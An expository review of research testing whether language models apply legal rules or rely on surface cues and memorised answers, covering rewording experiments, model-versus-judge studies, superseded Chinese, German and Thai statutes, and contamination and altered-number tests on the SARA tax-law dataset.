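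None of the 15 was a reasoning model, and all had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first. Purushothama and colleagues accept that their results may understate what models can do. In newer experiments, wording still matters, at least for small models. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters whether the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life. Rewording the question without changing its meaning reversed between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts, depending on the model. With 30 cases per model, the higher figure is seven verdicts.

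The same experiment also asked about Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment, instead of Article 8. This changed between 31.0% and 58.6% of verdicts. The correct verdict doesn't always change with the article, since the same facts can violate both articles or neither. The comparison shows why a test of legal changes needs rewording as a baseline. If a third of the verdicts changed, a researcher might attribute all of those changes to the new article, when rewording alone could have changed more than half as many.

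### Hidden terms in real contracts

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), who defend Newsom's suggestion, report a result more favorable to models. In *Generative Gap Filling*, they took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. The parties' own wording served as the correct answer, although critics had objected that legal meaning has no accessible truth against which to grade a model. Lay readers chose correctly about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance. Experienced lawyers chose correctly 59% of the time, and models 88%.

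The researchers then made changes that should alter the answer. When they changed individual terms, the models' predictions moved in the direction the new terms implied. They also rewrote contracts to favour the other side while leaving the law and market practice as they were, and the predictions followed the text. A model relying only on what such contracts usually provide would not be expected to change its predictions.

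However, the models relied heavily on what is usual in deals. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals are structured, and one third from the language of the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but were right about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual.

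The unusual terms resemble the hearsay questions on which cue and rule conflict. A model that always supplied the standard term would get almost all of them wrong, so a score of 60% is good evidence that the models were reading the contract. That score is far below 88%, though still higher than any group of people achieved. Market practice is legitimate evidence of what the parties would have wanted when a judge is filling a gap, but it is less useful to a client who bargained for an exception to it.

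### Real judges and models on the same cases

The experiments described so far mostly use people as the standard. In other studies, researchers gave models cases they had first given to judges, and the models followed the law more closely than the judges did.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave U.S. federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal adapted from a real case before an international tribunal. They varied one legally relevant factor, whether precedent supported the lower court's decision, and one irrelevant factor, how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Law professors predicted that precedent would have the larger effect. The judges were influenced by the portrayal of the defendant, but precedent had no detectable effect.

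Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared it with the 31 judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. Students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran also tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, without success.

GPT-4o passed both halves of the test, because its decisions changed with the law and not with the irrelevant facts. But a model that sided with whichever party had a precedent to cite would have produced the same result. The precedent was also deliberately weak, so a judge who gave it little weight was not necessarily wrong.

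A later experiment is harder to pass by relying on a cue. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a dispute over a car accident. The experiment varied the state where the court sat, the states where the accident happened and the parties lived, and which party was more sympathetic. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a flexible standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which in this case points to the parties' shared home state.

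| Court sits in | Accident in | Both parties live in | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

Always picking the place of the accident gives the right answer in two of the four rows. So does always picking the parties' home, or always picking Kansas. Getting all four right requires finding the approach that the court's own state uses and applying it to the facts.

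There was at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in a summary for the website Conflict of Laws, add that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident anyway. This looks much like surface matching by experienced lawyers. The judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs, but none towards the more sympathetic party.

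Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models in a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every condition, whether it was a rule or a standard, but some other models did not. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, also says the models were completely consistent and made no mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

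This is the best evidence in law that models can follow a rule where people stray from it. The answer reversed when the court was moved to another state and again when the accident was moved, while the sympathetic details made no difference. No single cue in the table explains that pattern. Nor does imitating the style of a judicial opinion, since an opinion can sound just as learned while applying the wrong state's law.

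The evidence covers only one narrow question in one invented case, which a lawyer had already organized. Klerman and Spamann had published their design years before GPT-5 appeared, so contamination is possible. The comparison with people is also imprecise. If 31 judges are split into two roughly equal groups and about half decide each way, the groups must differ by roughly 35 percentage points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. With 61 judges, they must differ by about 25. These experiments could therefore have missed a fairly large effect of the law on the judges. The evidence that judges are swayed by sympathy is weaker than the evidence that they depart from the law, because the larger experiment found no sympathy effect. Running one model a hundred times is also more like asking one judge repeatedly than asking a hundred different judges.

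### Consistency and good judging

A judge's job may involve more than following the rule. Posner and Saran ask whether GPT-4o's closer adherence to the law made it a better or worse judge, given that it decided as law students did. In the lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The follow-up counts any departure from the law as an error but says that some departures may be legitimate. A standard such as "most significant relationship" exists to give judges some discretion, and a judge who uses that discretion has not broken the law.

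According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner also suggested that models learn from the "official story" of judging. Published opinions explain outcomes by rules and precedents, and leave out much of what influenced the judge. A model trained on them might ignore sympathy because judges seldom admit to it in their opinions. Its formalism would then come partly from imitating legal prose, though imitation alone would not be enough to pick the right state in the accident case.

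Reasonableness judgments are a better test of whether rigidity causes errors, because the law deliberately leaves the term open. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with people on 25 such judgments. The models generally tracked the human answers, but their responses varied less than people's did, and they occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. That tendency would not cause an error in the accident case, but it could lead a model to ignore fog when judging whether a driver took reasonable care.

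Researchers can also mistake uniformity for accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models' criminal sentences with the average sentence chosen by judges. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the paper presents this as a sign that models can sentence more accurately. But individual judges' sentences vary around the average, so anything that reliably produces a typical sentence will be closer to it than most judges are. If the judges as a group are too harsh, a model that matches their average will be too harsh as well.

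Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) raise a different objection in *Generative Misinterpretation*. They argue that society accepts judges' opinions because they are supposed to record principled reasoning from legal sources to a conclusion, and that a persuasive text from a model doesn't prove that the model reasoned this way. This is a strong objection to admiring a model's opinion for its polish, but a weaker one to the accident experiment, which compares decisions across controlled changes and would give the same result if the models had written only "Kansas" or "Nebraska".

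### Contradictions planted in contracts

A lawyer reviewing a contract often has to find the problem, whereas a judge receives a dispute that someone else has already identified. Suppose one clause gives a buyer 30 days to pay and another, forty pages later, allows 45. Each clause looks ordinary, so a reader who only checks them one by one against familiar contract language will miss the contradiction, which can be found only by comparing the two.

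In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind by altering contracts from two existing collections. They produced more than 7,500 altered versions containing ten categories of flaw, and checked the flaws against official statutes with a retrieval system, which fetches relevant legal text for a language model to read. They then asked leading models to find each flaw and explain why it mattered. The models often missed subtle flaws and did even worse at giving a legal justification.

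This is a fairer test of reading than the falsified EU regulations, because the evidence of a flaw is in the contract or in the statute it violates, whereas the models could not tell which EU text was authentic. A missed flaw is still ambiguous evidence of surface matching, since a model may recognize that two payment deadlines conflict when it sees them together but fail to connect them when they are forty pages apart. The weaker explanations are more direct evidence of a gap in legal reasoning, as GPT-3.5's were on LegalBench.

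A test of how often a model detects flaws planted in contracts also needs to measure how often it objects to sound ones. A model that objected to every contract would catch all the planted flaws, but a lawyer would soon stop reading its warnings. Tests that use answer-changing edits need answer-preserving ones for the same reason.

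## Rare, invented and superseded rules

Researchers can also keep the facts the same and change the rule. Suppose an engineer promises not to join a competitor in the same city for a year after leaving, then quits and joins one. Most American states enforce such promises if their terms are reasonable, but California voids nearly all of them. An examiner could also invent a rule that such promises bind only employees who received a bonus in their last year. Once stated, all three rules take about the same effort to apply. A model that applies the stated rule should therefore do about equally well with each, while surface matching should work best with the rule most cases follow.

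### Majority, minority and invented rules

Doyle and Tucker ran this kind of experiment in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, a 2026 conference paper. They covered damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements, which are promises like the engineer's. In each area they compared a majority rule, which most states follow, a minority rule, which few follow, and a hypothetical rule, which no state has adopted. They told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, then gave it one of the rules and a set of facts. Each area had 8 to 12 sets of facts, simple enough that the answer was certain and written so that changing the rule changed the outcome.

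Models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules, and in between on hypothetical ones. Doyle and Tucker conclude that success on legal tasks may depend on how similar the tasks are to the training data, and that a common rule may interfere with a rarer one that contradicts it.

The order of the results matters because familiarity alone predicts a different one. Some courts have applied the minority rule and none has applied the invented rule, so the invented rule should do worst. A simple way to write the two influences is

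- accuracy = *b* + *f* − *i*

where *b* is the score on an unfamiliar rule with no rival, *f* is the benefit of having seen the rule before, and *i* is the harm done by a better-known rule that gives a different answer. For an invented rule, *f* is zero. It can beat the minority rule only if the majority rule does more harm to the minority rule than to the invented one, and the extra harm outweighs the benefit of familiarity.

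The majority rule contradicts both the minority rule and the invented rule, but it may interfere more with the minority rule because legal writers usually discuss the two together, often to explain why most courts reject the minority rule. The wording of one may therefore make a model more likely to produce the other. An invented rule has no such association, and its oddity may also make it obvious that the question is an exercise. Alternatively, the minority rules may have been harder to apply because they had more conditions or exceptions. The wrong answers on damages could help decide between these explanations. Many wrong sums are possible, so if models kept giving the one that follows from the majority rule, interference would be the likely cause.

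The experiment is also small. With ten sets of facts, each question changes the score by ten percentage points, and a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%. Pooling the three areas gives at most 36 sets. Testing more models on the same sets adds less evidence than it seems to, because one badly drafted question can cause all of them to answer wrongly. Using the same facts with each rule makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the ordering of the results supports a hypothesis about interference better than it supports an estimate of how large the interference is.

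Counting states is also a rough way to measure familiarity. California is one state out of fifty, but it is the most populous, and lawyers everywhere write about its ban on noncompetes. *Place Matters* (2025) compared how often GPT-4, Claude and Gemini made up legal facts about Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and found that the rate differed significantly by place. It also used a rough measure of familiarity, taking the size of the jurisdiction as a stand-in for the amount of training text. Three cities are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

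A chess experiment offers some evidence of interference outside law. In atomic chess, a capture also destroys the pieces around it. Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, collected 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. In these positions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. Higher reasoning effort narrowed the gap. Some of the loss may come from lack of practice at a rare game, so how often the models chose the ordinary best move would be better evidence of interference.

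Doyle and Tucker's test rewards a model for following whatever rule the prompt contains, but the falsified EU regulations showed that this is not always right. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tests for the opposite error. Its prompts contain worked examples that follow a made-up rule, then a question that calls for the real-world answer. The main score is the share of real-world answers among the real-world and made-up answers combined. A model that always used familiar rules would get a perfect score on this test and fail Doyle and Tucker's, and one that always followed the rule in the prompt would do the reverse, so passing both requires a model to identify which rule the question calls for.

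### Which version of a statute governs

Courts face that problem whenever a legislature changes the law. On January 1, 2021, China's Civil Code replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage, inheritance and other subjects. New law generally does not apply to earlier events, a principle known as non-retroactivity. A court deciding a dispute in 2023 over a guarantee from 2016 may therefore have to apply a repealed statute. Exceptions include cases where the old law had no rule on the point or the new law better protects the parties' rights.

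Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. In half of them the court had applied the Code, and in the other half the earlier statutes. The researchers gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions should apply. The court's own citations served as the gold answer. For each case,

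- score = provisions that the model and the court both cite in the same version ÷ provisions that either of them cites

Suppose a court cites three provisions of the old Contract Law. A model cites two of them correctly, gives the Civil Code version of the third and adds an irrelevant provision. Two of the model's four provisions match the court's, so the score is 0.5.

The nine models scored at least 0.70 when the Code governed and less than 0.25 when an earlier statute did. Citing the Code where an earlier statute governed accounted for 69% to 94% of each model's errors, weighted by the number of laws a case required, while the reverse mistake accounted for at most 14%.

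Ignorance of the old statutes does not explain this well. Huang and colleagues showed the same models 50 provisions from areas where the Code had changed the substance of the law and asked which statute each came from. The models scored between 0.88 and 1.00. One provision, for example, lets a dead child's descendants inherit in that child's place. The Code extended this right to the children of a dead brother or sister, so a version that mentions only a child's descendants comes from the old Succession Law. Every model also correctly answered at least 13 of 16 questions about when the Code applies to earlier events.

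Both quizzes offered only two options, and recognizing a rule is easier than recalling it. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name the version of a Chinese statute in force on a given date. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 60.6%, but it scored 92.9% when asked whether a given version was in force on a given date. In the naming task, models most often got only the version label wrong, and GPT-5.4 tended to leave it out. Recalling which of several amendments applied in a given year is harder than choosing between the Contract Law and the Civil Code, so these results qualify the claim that models know the versions but do not overturn it.

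### Knowing a rule and using it

Huang and colleagues then ran the old-law cases again with a reminder in the instructions to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity. The reminder did not specify which law to prefer. The table shows the results for the models at high reasoning settings, each averaged over four samples of 100 cases. LegalOne-8B is a small model trained on legal text.

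| Model | New law governs | Old law governs | Old law governs, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
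| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |

At its medium setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved even more, from 0.131 to 0.503. Claude Opus 4.6's score barely changed, and reached only 0.156 with a fuller hint that explained non-retroactivity and its exceptions.

A model can evidently answer questions about a rule correctly and apply it when reminded, yet not apply it without a reminder. Gemini did well on the quiz questions about old and new law, but it mostly didn't apply the old law until a one-line reminder was added, after which it did so far more often. The reminder closed a little under half of the gap between Gemini's old-law and new-law scores. It closed only about an eighth of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6, so missing the issue can't fully explain that model's gap.

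It is less clear that the reminder made the models better at choosing between old and new law, because Huang and colleagues tested it only on cases where the old law governed. A reminder that made a model cite old statutes indiscriminately would also raise its score on those cases, and the test would miss the errors it caused on cases governed by the new law.

Their results for newer models, run without hints, suggest that this is a real possibility. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from none to high, its old-law score rose from 0.029 to 0.333, but its new-law score fell from 0.803 to 0.596. Much of the gain was a shift from one kind of error to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.286 on old-law cases between no reasoning and medium effort and lost only 0.106 on new-law cases. Its old-law score of 0.410 at medium effort was the highest of any newer model, while Claude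 Opus 5.5 reached at most 0.323. All the newer models still did better when the new law governed.

Huang and colleagues think the reminder gets models to reconsider a choice they would otherwise make too quickly. In four models that they ran on their own computers, they measured how uncertain each model was about the next word wherever its trace mentioned a law or its effective date. With the reminder, uncertainty and accuracy both rose. This fits their interpretation, but uncertainty could also rise because a prompt that mentions retroactivity gives a model more to write about, regardless of how it reaches its final answer.

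They also report that general reasoning ability hardly predicts success on the old-law cases. Across 13 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the rank correlation between old-law scores and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was 0.15. It was 0.16 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions, and 0.19 for LiveCodeBench, a programming test with results for ten of the combinations. With the reminder, the correlations rose to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.70, respectively. On this account, the preference for new law keeps models from using their reasoning ability on the old-law cases unless they get the reminder.

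Qwen3-30B run without reasoning has a large effect on those figures, because it was near the bottom on the general tests but had the highest old-law score, 0.292. Leaving it out gives correlations of about 0.46, 0.40 and 0.64 without the reminder, and 0.54, 0.60 and 0.75 with the reminder, so most of the apparent jump disappears. There is no strong reason to exclude it, but a conclusion about reasoning in general should not depend so heavily on including it.

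### Courts' citations and the missing question about dates

The gold answers come from the courts' citations, so they can repeat the courts' mistakes. If a judge cited the old Contract Law by mistake, a model that correctly cited the Code would lose marks, and the case would be in the wrong half of the dataset. Two authors with legal training checked whether the text of about 1% of the judgments had been extracted accurately, but not whether the courts had cited the right law. Courts also differ in how many provisions they cite, which lowers scores in both halves. But court errors could explain a drop from 0.82 to 0.014 only if the courts were wrong in nearly all the old-law cases, and even then they would not explain the models' answers to the 16 questions on when the Code applies.

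The wording of the prompt is a more serious problem. The basic version requested the provisions that should apply "if you encounter the following legal case", and did not mention dates. A reader in 2026 could reasonably take this as a question about how today's law would treat such a dispute, in which case citing the Code is sensible. The gap would then partly reflect a different interpretation of the question.

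That reading also fits the models' quiz results better than rarity does. The old Contract Law had been in force since 1999, so models have probably seen a lot of text about it, unlike the rules in Doyle and Tucker's experiment that few or no states had adopted. But a lawyer given the same facts, with a guarantee dated 2016, should notice the date without a reminder, and a client may not know that it matters. The low scores therefore matter in practice, even if they provide little evidence about the models' capacity to reason.

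*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses a language model to write questions on German statutes instead of relying on courts' citations. Legal reviewers accepted 312 of the 697 questions. In one, a police officer stops an apparently drunk driver on March 3, 2017, and orders a blood sample without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, because the officer needed the judge's approval unless delay would endanger the investigation. An amendment that took effect on August 24 of that year let the police order such samples themselves. The question gives the date but does not mention that the law has changed.

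On 113 questions, each about one superseded provision, Claude Opus 4.5 received full marks for applying the right version 15% of the time when answering from memory, compared with 35% for ChatGPT-5.2 and 12% for DeepSeek v3.2. When a program took the date from the question and gave the models only provisions in force on that day, their best figures rose to 73%, 56% and 48%, respectively.

The instructions account for some of the poor results from memory. Prior and colleagues told the models to rely only on supplied legal texts and to decline if the information was insufficient, but supplied no texts in the memory condition. Claude declined 25 of the 113 questions, though excluding those raises its figure only to about 19%. The improvement with retrieval has two possible causes, because the program both chose the version of the law and supplied its text. The improvement therefore shows only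 that models can often apply a superseded rule once someone else has found it.

Prior and colleagues describe their evidence for a bias towards recent law as "mixed". Models did clearly better on questions set after October 2014 only when they could search the web. All of these questions required a superseded rule, so the comparison measures how well models handle older and more recent past law, and doesn't directly measure whether they prefer current law.

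### Changes of wording and changes of rule

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 1,670 problems taken from Thai court decisions. It gave the models either the provisions in force when the court ruled or the current text of the same provisions, so they did not have to remember or find the law. Three other language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme.

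Some amendments changed only the wording. The divorce law once divided property between "the man" and the woman and now divides it equally between the spouses, but the answer to a question about dividing two plots of land is the same under both versions. Other amendments changed the rule itself. One amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with a reference to just one of them, which removed a protection for buyers who had acquired property in good faith.

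Using the current text did not lower scores on the 331 problems where only the wording had changed, but it lowered them by 0.45 points on the 428 where the rule itself had changed. Longer amendments tend to change the substance more, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared amendments by size. Wording changes had almost no effect, whether small or large. Rule changes lowered scores by 0.21 points when the edit was smaller than the median and by 0.54 when it was larger.

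This is good evidence that the models used the content of the provisions. If they had ignored the text and answered from memory, changing the rule would have made no difference, and if they had relied on its exact phrasing, rewording it should have hurt their performance. Their reasoning was still often poor. Even when given the correct provisions, the best of the 13 models averaged 5.75 out of 10.

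Using the current text also hurt the models less than it might seem. Across all amended provisions, whether the rule or only the wording had changed, using the old text raised agreement with the court's verdict only from 57.6% to 59.2%. Most of the benefit was better reasoning behind verdicts that were already right. A test that scored only verdicts or only section numbers would have missed nearly all of this benefit, since models using the wrong version of the text still cited the right sections.

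Most legal benchmarks cannot detect such errors. Of the 53 that Akarajaradwong and colleagues audited, 44 cite statutes in at least some gold answers, but only nine fully record the version. The researchers say that none grades a model on the version, although the Chinese benchmark on their list does. In Thailand, 67% of Supreme Court decisions since 1935 cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. A benchmark built from old decisions and scored by section number can therefore give full credit for an answer based on a rule the court never applied.

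The strongest current models have much less trouble recalling the law. On 500 unpublished problems from the same collection, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 with a tool that searched the law in force at the time. It invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited from memory. The open-weight models scored between 0.95 and 3.92 from memory, and between 1.90 and 6.38 when given the court's provisions, so they lacked both knowledge of the law and skill in applying it. All the models were given the date of the decision, and the search tool filtered out other versions of the law. Claude Fable 5.1's scores therefore don't show whether, without that date, it would notice that an old case has to be decided under the law in force at the time.

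## Changed numbers in tax law, and inference by a logic program

Tax statutes are easy to change in a controlled way. If a researcher replaces one income threshold with another, the rest of the wording stays the same, and a computer can calculate how much the correct tax changes. A model that repeats a memorized answer or still applies the real threshold will then give the wrong figure.

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, introduced SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment. They simplified nine sections of the US federal tax code and wrote 376 short cases. In 276 cases, the task is to say whether a statement is true under the statutes. In the other 100, it is to calculate how much tax someone owes. The researchers also translated every statute and case by hand into Prolog, a programming language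 that derives what follows from a set of facts and rules. With these translations, Prolog answers every question correctly, by design. The language models of 2020 did no better than guessing on the true-or-false cases, and leaving out the statutes made little difference to their scores.

Newer models score above 90% on those cases. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, asked how much of this performance comes from having seen the dataset. They tested whether models recognise the original cases, then changed the numbers in them. They also had the model only translate each case into Prolog and left the inference to a symbolic solver, a conventional program that derives answers from rules and facts written in formal logic.

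### One tax bill by two routes

The following case adapts an example from Holzenberger's (2021) lecture slides, *Statutory Reasoning*. Alice married Bob in 2008, and Bob died in October 2016. In 2017 Alice has not remarried. She pays for the house where she lives with their dependent son Charlie, and her taxable income is $40,000. How much tax does she owe for 2017?

Alice is a "surviving spouse", which the statute defines as someone whose spouse died in either of the two previous years and who keeps up a home for a dependent child. Surviving spouses pay the lower rates for married couples filing jointly, so she owes $5,535 plus 28% of her income above $36,900, or $6,403. The surface cue, that she has no husband in 2017, suggests the rates for unmarried people. At those rates she would owe $3,315 plus 28% of her income above $22,100, or $8,327.

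On the direct route, the model receives the statutes, the case and the question as ordinary text. It has to find the surviving-spouse rule, check the conditions, choose the right tax bracket and do the sum. On the solver route, it only turns the case into Prolog facts. The marriage and the death might become:

```
marriage_(wedding).
agent_(wedding, alice).
agent_(wedding, bob).
start_(wedding, "2008-05-29").
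death_(bobs_death).
agent_(bobs_death, bob).
start_(bobs_death, "2016-10-22").
end_(bobs_death, "2016-10-22").
```

Further lines record the house, Charlie and the income. The solver combines these facts with the hand-written rules and returns $6,403. The solver determines whether Alice is a surviving spouse, but the model can still cause a wrong answer. If the model leaves out that Charlie lives in the house, the solver cannot establish that Alice is a surviving spouse, so it applies the unmarried rates and returns $8,327 without warning that anything is missing.

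### Recognising the original wording

To check for contamination, Kordjamshidi and colleagues adapted a method from *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023). In the quiz, a model is given an original test item and three paraphrases that replace a few words with synonyms. It must pick the original or choose a fifth option, "none". A model that has never seen the item should find the choice difficult.

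Models also tend to favour some positions in a list regardless of what is there. The researchers therefore begin with a quiz containing four paraphrases and no original, and note which positions the model picks less than a fifth of the time. They put the original in each of these unpopular positions in turn, take the best result, and correct it for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

- κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

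Here *p*ₒ is how often the model picks the original, and *p*ₑ is how often it picks the same position when that position holds a paraphrase. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4 picked one position 2% of the time when it held a paraphrase and 95% of the time when it held the original. Kappa is therefore 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95, which Golchin and Surdeanu interpret as a minimum contamination level of 95%.

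For SARA, the minimum estimates run from 24.5% for GPT-4o to 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.1 at 46.9%. Separate evidence suggests that OpenAI knew the dataset. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) reports that OpenAI took the facts for a tax demonstration at GPT-4's launch from a SARA case. GPT-4's answer of $10,597.68 was wrong. OpenAI believed it was correct, and the paper traces that belief to the SARA file.

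The quiz may overstate contamination in strong models, because they might work out which option is the original without having seen it. The instructions for writing the SARA paraphrases asked for different words to change in each one. At any point in the text, most options will therefore tend to keep the original word, so the option that agrees most with the others is likely to be the original. Golchin and Surdeanu tested for false alarms on items that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had not seen, and the quiz detected at most 5% contamination. But those models are much weaker than Gemini 3 Pro, and Kordjamshidi and colleagues report no such check on newer models.

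Their figures for the true-or-false cases do not support their claim that contamination goes with high scores on the direct route but is only weakly related to scores on the solver route. Across the nine models with a contamination estimate and scores on both routes, the correlation between contamination and accuracy is about 0.70 on the direct route and 0.75 on the solver route, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. For tax computation, the correlations are about 0.76 and 0.48. Nine models are too few for precise comparisons, but the simplest explanation is that more capable models do better at most things, including the contamination quiz.

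### New statutes and new cases

Changing the numbers tests for remembered answers more directly. Kordjamshidi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to change figures in the statutes and, separately, amounts in the cases by up to 30%. They made the same changes in the Prolog versions and ran those to get the new gold answers. They instructed the models to follow the supplied statute even where it conflicted with their prior knowledge, which avoids the ambiguity in the experiment with falsified EU regulations.

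The table shows accuracy in per cent on the direct route, for the 100 true-or-false cases that the researchers classed as needing arithmetic.

| Model | Original | New amounts in the case | New figures in the statute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 85 | 84 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
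| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

Paraphrasing made no such difference. GPT-5 scored 90% on the 172 cases classed as conceptual, both before and after the rewording. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination has "substantially inflated" the reported performance of leading models, and that these models are robust to new wording but unstable when reasoning about new cases.

Part of the drop probably comes from harder questions. The researchers wrote the new false statements by changing the correct tax by about 1% to 5%. In Alice's case, a false statement might be that she owes $6,595 instead of $6,403, and rejecting it requires an exact calculation. At least some of the original false statements were much easier to reject. In one, which the website ATYUN reproduces in its copy of SARA's data card, Alice gets one exemption of $2,000 under a particular subsection, but the statement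 claims that her exemptions total $6,000. That differs from the correct total by far more than 5%, so a rough estimate is enough to reject it.

The 1% to 5% shift does not directly explain the results when only the statute changed, because that version kept the original statements and used Prolog to recompute which were true. But a small change to a tax rate can make a correct amount slightly wrong, which would also produce near misses. The paper does not report how many near misses there were.

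Memorisation also does not explain the pattern across models. Nine strong models started at 95% to 99%, and all nine scored between 83% and 86% after either single change. If remembered answers had raised the original scores, the models that recognised more of the dataset should have lost more. But GPT-5.1 lost almost as much as Gemini 3 Pro, although its contamination estimate was about half as high. Claude Opus 4, with an estimate of 60.2%, lost no more from both changes together than from one.

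Such similar scores suggest that each altered set contains about 15 statements that strong models generally get wrong. Those statements may be hard, or some of their gold answers may be wrong, since people checked only a subset of the new cases. Comparing the models' answers statement by statement would help show which. It might also explain the odd result that GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5 by 11 points when both the case and the statute had changed.

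The contrast with paraphrasing is also hard to interpret because the researchers paraphrased one group of cases and changed the numbers in another, so the difference in scores may partly reflect differences between the groups. A model could also keep its score after paraphrasing by relying on memory, since the correct answer stays the same.

### Computing the tax itself

The problem of near misses doesn't arise in the tax-computation cases, because the model has to produce the amount itself. The drops in these cases are much smaller. GPT-5's score fell from 80% to 76% with new amounts in the case, 77% with new figures in the statute and 74% with both. The twelve models averaged 58% on the original cases and 53%, 56% and 50%, respectively, on the altered versions.

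Differences of a few points for a single model mean little. The percentages for the original cases fit a set of 96, the number *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) gives for the LegalBench version of these cases. If the set is that size, GPT-5's 80% represents 77 correct answers and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The average fall of nearly nine points with both changes is harder to dismiss, since ten of the twelve models did worse. Some of the fall may well come from models remembering the original answers. If so, their wrong answers should often equal the tax in the original dataset, but Kordjamshidi and colleagues report only how often the models were right.

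### When a solver draws the conclusion

On the solver route, GPT-5 scored 95% on the true-or-false arithmetic cases in all four versions. GPT-4o improved from 10% to 82% on the original tax computations, or from 10 cases to 79, which is far too large a gain to be noise. GPT-4o could evidently extract the facts from most of the cases, so its low direct score came mostly from trouble finding and applying the rules or doing the arithmetic. GPT-5 gained only three cases on the same computations, from 77 to 80.

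The next table gives the average accuracy of all twelve models, in per cent.

| Task and route | Original | New amounts in the case | New figures in the statute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false with arithmetic, direct | 93 | 83 | 83 | 78 |
| True or false with arithmetic, solver | 94 | 95 | 94 | 92 |
| Tax owed, direct | 58 | 53 | 56 | 50 |
| Tax owed, solver | 83 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

The solver route remained stable under new statutes largely because of how the experiment was designed. When the researchers changed a statute, they also changed the Prolog rule, which the solver then applied. The model only had to translate the facts of a case whose text had not changed, so its score does not measure whether it could have read and applied the new statute. A tax office using this method would have to update the rules itself each time the legislature changed the law.

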